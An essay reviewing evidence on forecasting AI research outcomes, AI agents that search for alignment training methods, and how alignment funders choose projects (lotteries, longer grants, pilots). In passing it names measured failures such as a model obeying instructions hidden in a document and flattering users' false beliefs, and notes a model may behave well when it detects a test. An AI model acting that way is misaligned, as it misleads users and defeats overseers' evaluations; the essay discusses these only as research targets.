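Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on the same benchmarks, and tested predictions of which method had won on more of them. The human test used 45 pairs on five topics, including alignment. Five researchers judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it, and 68% of them had published on the topic.

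The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be between about 34% and 64%, so they may have had some skill, but probably not much.

The experts' individual answers matched the majority vote 75.1% of the time. This is weak evidence of consensus, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people flipping coins would match their majority about 69% of the time. Wen and colleagues also looked at pairs where the more mathematically complex method had lost, and found that complexity often misled the experts, a shared bias that can make them agree on the wrong answer.

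A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons got 29 of the 45 pairs right, seven more than the experts. That difference could be chance, but on the full set of 1,585 pairs the model was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% without the training. The written descriptions therefore contain useful clues about which method will win.

Some of those clues may have little to do with merit. Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old one, so a model could do well by recognising which method the paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues checked for a simple version of this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won. The system also got 63.6% right on unpublished ideas, whose results it couldn't have seen. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that small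 models trained on past outcomes could match or beat the leading general models.

Predicting a benchmark result is a much narrower task than choosing a research agenda, because someone could predict results very well without knowing whether the benchmark matters.

Ratings of an idea can also change once someone has tried it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. When reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea read the finished projects, ratings fell much further for the model's ideas, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

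So a project can seem better as a proposal than it turns out to be, and reviewers who see only proposals can't correct for this. The final measure here was also reviewers' opinion, but they were judging completed work, which gave them more information.

### Researchers' ideas and AI agents' methods

Safety research has at least one comparison with measured results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that benchmarks can measure, such as endorsing a user's false belief or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

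The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model behaves well in 60% of cases before training and 90% afterwards, the method has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the benchmark results for each failure, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

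For comparison, 28 researchers averaging two and a half years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each, and Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that experienced people have trouble predicting what will work.

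But the comparison favors the agents, which made about 150 attempts at each failure and received a score after each one, while the researchers had a single attempt and no feedback. The best of 150 scores is also partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 5 points, the top score would be about 13 points too high.

Anthropic reported that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the six researchers closed 20% on average. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was 20% above the best human proposal, so that proposal must have closed about 68%. One of the six researchers therefore came fairly close to the agents on the first try.

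Chen and colleagues also started 30 searches from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups reached similar scores. Agents could abandon the researcher's idea after a fair trial, and all had read the same literature. Even so, the result suggests that expert guidance matters less when testing an idea takes half an hour and gives a clear score.

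Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found something similar for the design of experiments in *TasteVal*. Across eight machine learning problems, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, though the margin of error ran from 1.15 to 4.37. The problems were fixed in advance, so the test didn't cover choosing what to study.

Anthropic reported that in an earlier experiment on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap for about $18,000. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and that some problems are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

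AI agents might not free a field from its habits either. Of the methods that Chen's agents tried to address flattery of users' beliefs, 98% relied on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusual methods, performance on the benchmarks was as good or better. In separate behavioural audits, the unusual method did much better on one failure and worse on another.

### How alignment funders choose

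Several funders of alignment research rely on the kind of judgment that these experiments tested. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder. Typically, a staff member investigates a proposal, consults outside researchers where necessary, and recommends a decision to senior colleagues. In 2025 the organization also held an open call for technical safety research, with about $40 million available. The call listed 21 research areas, and applicants first submitted a description of up to 300 words.

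A short first application makes it easy for an outsider to apply. But the list of areas may discourage outsiders whose work isn't on it, since they may assume there is no point in applying even if the funder would have been interested.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $34 million in 2025, largely from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It asks several recommenders how valuable they think additional money would be to each applicant. An algorithm then combines their answers, favouring projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes.

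Governments and companies make up much of the rest. The UK AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from several public and private backers. AI companies mostly decide internally what their safety teams will study, and they have some influence over newcomers too. In the fellowship that supplied the proposals for the study by Baig and colleagues, established researchers pitched projects to the fellows.

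Companies rarely publish what they spend on alignment, so it is hard to calculate each funder's share. Individual grants can be very large. According to thezvi's *AI #176 Part 1*, Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to a single organisation, Resolution. That is four times what Coefficient Giving had set aside for the 2025 call.

Concentration of funding decisions matters most for unusual proposals. Suppose a good but strange agenda has a 10% chance of persuading any one funder. Its chance of persuading at least one is 65% with ten funders who decide independently, but only 19% with two. If those two both follow the same adviser, the chance falls to 10%.

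### Lotteries and individual champions

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals and then draw lots among those they consider good enough to fund. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for some of its grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when it can't separate proposals near the cutoff.

The case for choosing among proposals by lottery depends on how finely reviewers can rank good ones. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that projects with better review scores produced more papers and citations. A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data and found that scores predicted these outcomes poorly within the top fifth. A lottery would therefore lose little if it were limited to strong proposals, but would waste money if it included all of them.

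If safety researchers' first impressions agree only 53% of the time, the choice of reviewer already works rather like a lottery. Drawing proposals openly by lot would at least be fair, but it wouldn't help a proposal that every reviewer dislikes for the same reason, because they would reject it before the draw.

A second remedy is to let each reviewer fund one proposal whatever the others think. Denmark's Villum Foundation has done this in a programme for unconventional research. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of loving a proposal, a panel of five that decides by majority would fund it about 6% of the time. When one enthusiast is enough, the chance is 67%, provided the enthusiast doesn't prefer another proposal.

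This also lets in more bad proposals. One that appeals to only 5% of reviewers would almost never win a majority but would have a champion 23% of the time. The arrangement makes sense if a few large successes can make up for many failures, as most alignment funders hope. There is little evidence on how such projects turn out. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI, made partly because of one researcher's enthusiasm, is a rough example, but it is hard to judge because nobody has shown whether that line of work would succeed.

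### Longer grants

The best-known evidence on longer grants is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They studied life scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute supports each investigator for at least five years, lets them change direction and is fairly forgiving at the first review. NIH grants usually pay for a specified project over a shorter period, and renewal depends more on results.

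The Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than similarly accomplished scientists who relied mainly on NIH grants, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also published more papers that attracted fewer citations than any of their earlier ones. We would expect both more successes and more failures if the scientists were taking greater risks.

However, the institute did not choose investigators at random. It may have recognised people who were about to do their best work, and comparing past records can't fully correct for that. Its investigators also received more money and prestige, so the length of the appointment may not explain their results. The study is decent evidence that the combination of generous and patient funding helps excellent scientists, but weaker evidence on whether a longer grant alone would help an average one.

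In alignment, a longer grant would mainly help work that can't show results quickly. The proposals that served as models for the study by Baig and colleagues were designed for one or two people over four months. Researchers who must show results in that time will tend to avoid questions that need three years. But a longer grant can waste time and money if an agenda is hopeless or if powerful AI arrives before the grant ends.

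### Outside reviewers and recorded predictions

Reviewers from another area are less likely to share the field's biases, but they also know less about it. The studies of NIH panels described earlier suggest that insiders' knowledge improves decisions slightly more than their favouritism harms them. Baig and colleagues recommend narrower expertise for future tests, because their reviewers sometimes rated proposals in areas they didn't know well. A funder could leave the technical details to specialists and use outsiders for other work, such as asking why a whole approach is missing from the list of areas.

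Funders could use recorded predictions to learn which reviewers to trust later, though the predictions don't improve the current decision. Each reviewer would write down the chance that a project will reach a stated result by a stated date. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 20 projects a 10% chance, and six succeed. If 10% were right, six or more would succeed only about 1% of the time, so the reviewer is almost certainly too pessimistic.

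Experts in some fields can predict reasonably well which findings will hold up. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues let psychologists bet on whether 41 published findings would be confirmed when other researchers repeated the experiments. The market prices were right 71% of the time, compared with 58% for a survey of the same participants. The market may have done better because betting rewarded people for admitting what they didn't know, or because it gave more weight to those who knew most.

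Reviewers' predictions about rejected projects are hard to test because those projects usually produce no results. A lottery that includes some poorly rated proposals can help, because the ones it funds produce results that test the low ratings. Funders of alignment research would also need a definition of success that everyone accepts, which is easier to write for a four-month project than for a research agenda.

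### When a pilot is worth paying for

A funder who doesn't trust anyone's predictions can pay for a small trial first. Suppose a research agenda costs 10, has a 5% chance of success and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If the funder funds all of it without a trial, the expected result is 0.05 × 100 − 10, a loss of 5.

Now suppose a pilot costs 0.5 and that 80% of good agendas pass it, along with 10% of bad ones. The chance that an agenda is good and passes is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. The chance that it is bad and passes is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. The funder therefore pays the full cost 13.5% of the time and gets a success 4% of the time:

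0.04 × 100 − 0.135 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.15

The pilot turns an expected loss of 5 into an expected gain of 2.15. An agenda that passes has a 30% chance of success, well above the 10% at which full funding breaks even. The table shows what happens if the pilot is less reliable and the funder still backs every agenda that passes.

| Good agendas that pass | Bad agendas that pass | Chance of success after passing | Expected gain |
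|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 2.15 |
| 50% | 10% | 21% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 30% | 12% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 30% | 8% | −1.10 |

In the last case, a funder who knew how unreliable the pilot was would save money by not running it. The loss of 1.10 comes from overestimating the pilot's reliability.

A bad agenda can pass a safety pilot because its method works on today's models but not on more capable ones, or because the model behaves well when it detects a test. A good agenda can also fail because it needs more time or a better model. For example, a funder might well have stopped supporting deep neural networks after a small trial in the early 1990s, given the computers and data then available.

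A second pilot helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. In the case where 80% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones pass, requiring those agendas to pass a second, equally reliable pilot with independent errors raises the expected gain from 0.25 to 1.36. If the second pilot uses the same kind of model and test, it will probably let through the same bad agendas and add only its cost.

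A funder also needs expert judgment to choose which agendas get a pilot. With the original pilot, testing produces an expected loss if fewer than about 2% of the agendas tested are good. Experts therefore need to screen out enough bad agendas to stay above that share, but they don't need to identify which of the rest are good.

Pilots also favour agendas that can show results early. DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders after cheap comparisons, but no equivalent exists for a theory of idealised agents. AI agents may widen this difference, because Chen's agents cost about $4 an hour to run and work best where a benchmark already exists. Making a pilot cheaper can matter less than keeping it accurate. In the example, cutting the pilot's cost by 90% adds 0.45 to the expected gain, while letting 30% of bad agendas pass instead of 10% subtracts 1.90. A funder with a budget for pilots would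 often do better to find out how well past pilots predicted later results than to run more of them.
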